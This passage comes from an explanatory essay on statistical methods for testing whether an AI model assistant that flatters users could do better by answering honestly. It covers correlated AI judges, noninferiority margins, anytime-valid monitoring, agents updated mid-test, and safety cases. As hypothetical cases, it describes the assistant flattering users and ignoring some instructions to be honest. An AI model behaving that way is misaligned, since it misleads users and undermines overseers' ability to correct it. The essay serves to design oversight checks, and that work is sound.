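The second alarm multiplies the odds by 16 only if the two checks make their errors independently. Suppose both rely on an AI judge that overrates honest answers, so the second check repeats 60% of the first check's false alarms instead of 5%. The second alarm then multiplies the odds by only 0.80/0.60, which raises the probability from 64% to 70%. If the second check repeats 80% of false alarms, its alarm adds no evidence. A larger sample doesn't help much either. *Why Most Results of Socio-Technical Security User Studies Are False* (2021) calculates that in strongly biased studies, extra data does little to reduce the risk that a positive result is false.

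Using several AI judges provides less independence than their number suggests. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine language models from seven model families decide how pairs of sentences were logically related, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The formula for the effective number of votes is

```
effective votes  =  k / [ 1 + (k − 1) × φ ]  =  9 / ( 1 + 8 × 0.391 )  ≈  2.2
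```

where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. Even with an unlimited number of judges, the effective number can't exceed 1/0.391, or about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, not the 99.99% that independent judges of the same accuracy would achieve. The whole panel did no better than its best member.

Kohli deliberately sampled many items that people disagree on, so some of the shared "errors" may be reasonable readings. But the effective number was also about two when judges instead chose the better of two answers. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports that judges from different providers are about as correlated as judges from the same provider. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) finds correlated errors even between language models and a different kind of automated judge. If the first check used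 an AI judge, a better second check would use people or records of what happened.

Lawlor and colleagues use "triangulation" to mean combining approaches whose main biases are unrelated. Running several statistical methods on one dataset doesn't count, because they share its measurement errors and missing variables. By this standard, four off-policy estimates from the same log are a single check.

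The strongest evidence comes from combining approaches whose likely biases point in opposite directions. Overriding single answers for users accustomed to flattery makes honesty look worse than it would be in the long run, while a trial with volunteers makes it look better. If honesty does better in both, neither bias can explain both results. Lawlor and colleagues also require the approaches to address the same question and to take account of how long each exposure lasts. A two-week test and a twelve-week test can disagree without either being wrong. *A guide for planning triangulation studies to investigate complex causal questions* recommends choosing the approaches together in advance, which also stops operators from selecting only the checks that agree.

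### Why "no difference found" does not mean "optimal"

A test can fail to find a difference because its sample is too small. *Evaluating rural health outcomes* cites a survey of 88 medical reports on whether treatments were equivalent. In 59 of them, the researchers claimed equivalence only because an ordinary test had found no significant difference.

To support a verdict of "optimal", operators have to reverse the test. They choose a margin, the largest gain they could accept missing, then assume that honesty beats flattery by at least that much and look for evidence against that assumption. *Using Noninferiority Tests to Evaluate Telemedicine and E-Health Services* describes the usual method, which relies on a two-sided 90% confidence interval. The verdict is supported for flattery if the upper end of the interval for honesty's advantage is below the margin.

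The sample-size formula used earlier covers both kinds of test:

```
n  =  ( z_error + z_power )²  ×  [ p_H(1 − p_H)  +  p_F(1 − p_F)/19 ]  /  d²

detect a ten-point gap             (1.96 + 0.84)²  ×  ( 0.16 + 0.011 )  /  0.10²   ≈     134
rule out a gain above two points   (1.64 + 0.84)²  ×  ( 0.21 + 0.011 )  /  0.02²   ≈   3,400
```

The first line is the earlier test, where d is the gap to detect and the starting assumption is no gap. In the second line, d is the margin, and the starting assumption is a gain of at least two points. If both rates are really 70%, the second test has an 80% chance of rejecting that assumption. It uses 1.64 instead of 1.96 because only an error in one direction matters. Most of the increase in the number of answers needed comes from the margin, which is a fifth of the ten-point gap and so requires 25 times as many. At a 5% holdout, 3,400 honest answers take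 about 68,000 conversations.

Dunn, Copas and Brocklehurst (2018) point out in *Superiority and non-inferiority* that ruling out a gap is no harder than detecting one of the same size. A one-sided test to detect a two-point advantage would need about 3,300 honest answers. Operators would need far fewer answers if they chose a wider margin. *A review of UK publicly funded non-inferiority trials* found a median margin of eight percentage points among trials that compared proportions. With that margin, about 210 honest answers would be enough, but an agent that passed could still be losing almost eight approvals per hundred answers.

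A carelessly run test is easier to pass. Axelsson (2025), in *Equivalence and non-inferiority trials in the evaluation of non-pharmacological interventions*, warns that poor delivery of treatments can hide a real difference between them. If the assistant ignores 40% of the instructions to be honest, a true advantage of three points shrinks to 1.8, which is within the two-point margin.

### Many comparisons at once

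An operator who tests five alternatives in each of 20 situations makes 100 comparisons. If the agent already takes the best action in every situation, about five comparisons will raise false alarms at the 5% level. If ten of the 100 alternatives are better by ten points, the operator can expect eight true alarms and 4.5 false ones, so 64% of the alarms are true, as before.

A threshold of 0.05% for each comparison would keep the chance of any false alarm near 5%, but it would raise the number of answers per comparison from 134 to about 320, or 32,000 in total. It takes fewer answers to test everything at 5% and repeat only the comparisons that raise an alarm, using fresh conversations. This requires about 15,000 answers in total and leaves an average of 6.4 true alarms and 0.2 false ones, but it misses an average of 3.6 of the ten better alternatives instead of two. Repeating a test removes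 only errors due to chance, so a biased design will produce the same false alarm again.

### Watching the results as they arrive

Operators who want to check results every day need an anytime-valid test, which allows for repeated looks. Johari, Pekelis and Walsh (2015), in *Always Valid Inference*, explain that someone who keeps running an ordinary test and stops at the first significant result is certain to get a false alarm eventually. By 10,000 observations, the false-alarm rate can be more than double the nominal rate. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) simulated this by testing after every ten respondents, from 100 to 2,500. The ordinary test produced far too many false alarms, while the anytime-valid test kept the rate below 5%.

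A running score shows how such a test can work. It starts at 1. After each honest answer, the operators multiply it by 0.8/0.7 if the user approves and by 0.2/0.3 if not. If honesty's true approval rate is 70%, the same as flattery's, the score doesn't grow on average:

```
0.7 × (0.8/0.7)  +  0.3 × (0.2/0.3)  =  0.8 + 0.2  =  1
```

*Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) describes Ville's inequality, the result that makes this useful. The inequality implies that such a score has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, however often anyone checks it. If honesty's true rate is 80%, the score reaches 20 after about 120 answers on average, so monitoring need not take much data. This simple version assumes the operators know flattery's rate exactly and guess honesty's rate in advance. Johari and colleagues avoid the guess by averaging over many possible effects.

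Operators may prefer a range of plausible values to a single score. A confidence sequence is a series of intervals that has, for example, a 95% chance of containing the true value at every moment. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) gives a simple one:

```
estimate  ±  √[ ln( π²n² / (3 × 0.05) ) / (2n) ]        (here π = 3.14…)
```

After 134 honest answers, this interval is ±23 points, compared with about ±7 for an ordinary interval. If honesty earns 80%, the lower limit rises above 70% only after about 890 answers. But if it earns 30%, the upper limit falls below 70% after about 36 answers, so the operators can end a test that users dislike.

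The intervals in *Anytime-valid off-policy inference for contextual bandits* (Waudby-Smith, Wu and colleagues, 2022) adapt to how much the outcomes vary. *Anytime-valid Optimal Policy Identification* (2026) uses related intervals to pick the best of several policies. *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* (2026) corrects automatic scores with human audits, and its intervals stay valid even when earlier results influence which cases the operators audit and when they stop.

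### Agents that change during the test

The intervals of Waudby-Smith and colleagues also remain valid while the agent learns and the mix of situations changes. They require overlap, so they cannot be used on logs from an agent that always picks its highest-scoring action.

The drift must also not result from the agent's own actions. If it does, the interval still covers a well-defined average, but that average depends on the agent's earlier actions and doesn't show what would have happened if the other policy had run from the start. Anytime-valid statistics therefore can't replace a user-level holdout when flattery has changed what users expect.

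An average over the whole test can also misrepresent the current agent if the agent was updated during the test. Suppose an update halfway through raises approval of the usual answers from 70% to 78%, while approval of honest answers stays at 80%. The average gap is six points, but the current agent's gap is only two. Operators should log the agent's version with each decision and analyse each version separately.

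Small losses can also add up over repeated updates. Axelsson describes this problem for medical treatments, where it can arise if each new treatment only has to be almost as good as the last. If a test allows any loss under two points, five updates could each pass and together lose almost ten. Operators can prevent this by comparing each new version with the same fixed reference.

### Who should bear the burden of proof?

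Two HIV trials show how much the choice of default can matter. Dunn and colleagues compare SECOND-LINE and EARNEST, which both tested a newer drug, raltegravir, against standard drugs in second-line treatment. SECOND-LINE was designed to show that raltegravir was not much worse. Raltegravir did 1.8 points better (interval from 4.7 worse to 8.3 better), and the investigators concluded that it was an acceptable alternative. EARNEST was designed to show that raltegravir was superior. It did 4.2 points better (interval from 2.4 worse to 10.7 better), and the investigators concluded that there was no advantage in switching.

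The assistant's results can also be inconclusive. If 134 honest answers earn 70% approval, that proves neither the critics' claim that the assistant is stuck nor its operators' claim that it is within two points of the best.

There are good reasons to put the burden of proof on operators, who hold the logs and control the randomisation. A stuck agent also produces no evidence against itself, so critics may never be able to prove their case from its records. Other industries already require something similar, called a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) cites a standard definition of a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular setting. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) describes a version in which AI developers must show that their product's risks stay below a regulator's limits. According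 to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), several leading developers now mention safety cases in their risk frameworks, but few use them so far and experts disagree about whether they suit general-purpose AI.

The main argument against this is that nobody can prove an answer is the best possible one. Even ruling out a two-point gain in 100 comparisons would take about 340,000 test answers, some of them worse than what users would otherwise have received. Small companies could not afford it, and if most agents are healthy, most of the expense would bring no benefit. A strict rule might also lead operators to replace an agent with an older system that nobody has tested either.

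A sensible compromise is to divide the burden of proof between critics and operators. Critics would have to name a plausible alternative and an outcome that matters, and operators would then have to test that alternative or explain why they can't. Where mistakes would be serious or irreversible, operators should have to produce the evidence before deployment. Someone other than the operators should check that the test was carried out properly, because a careless test can miss a real difference, which favours whoever hopes to find none.

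The verdict should also list the findings that would overturn it. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) includes an example safety case for a coding agent that records "defeaters", findings that would overturn a particular claim. For the assistant, the claim might be that blunt corrections would gain no more than two points of approval on arithmetic questions. Its defeaters would include evidence that users had adapted to flattery, that the assistant had ignored some of the overrides, or that a gentler correction does better.
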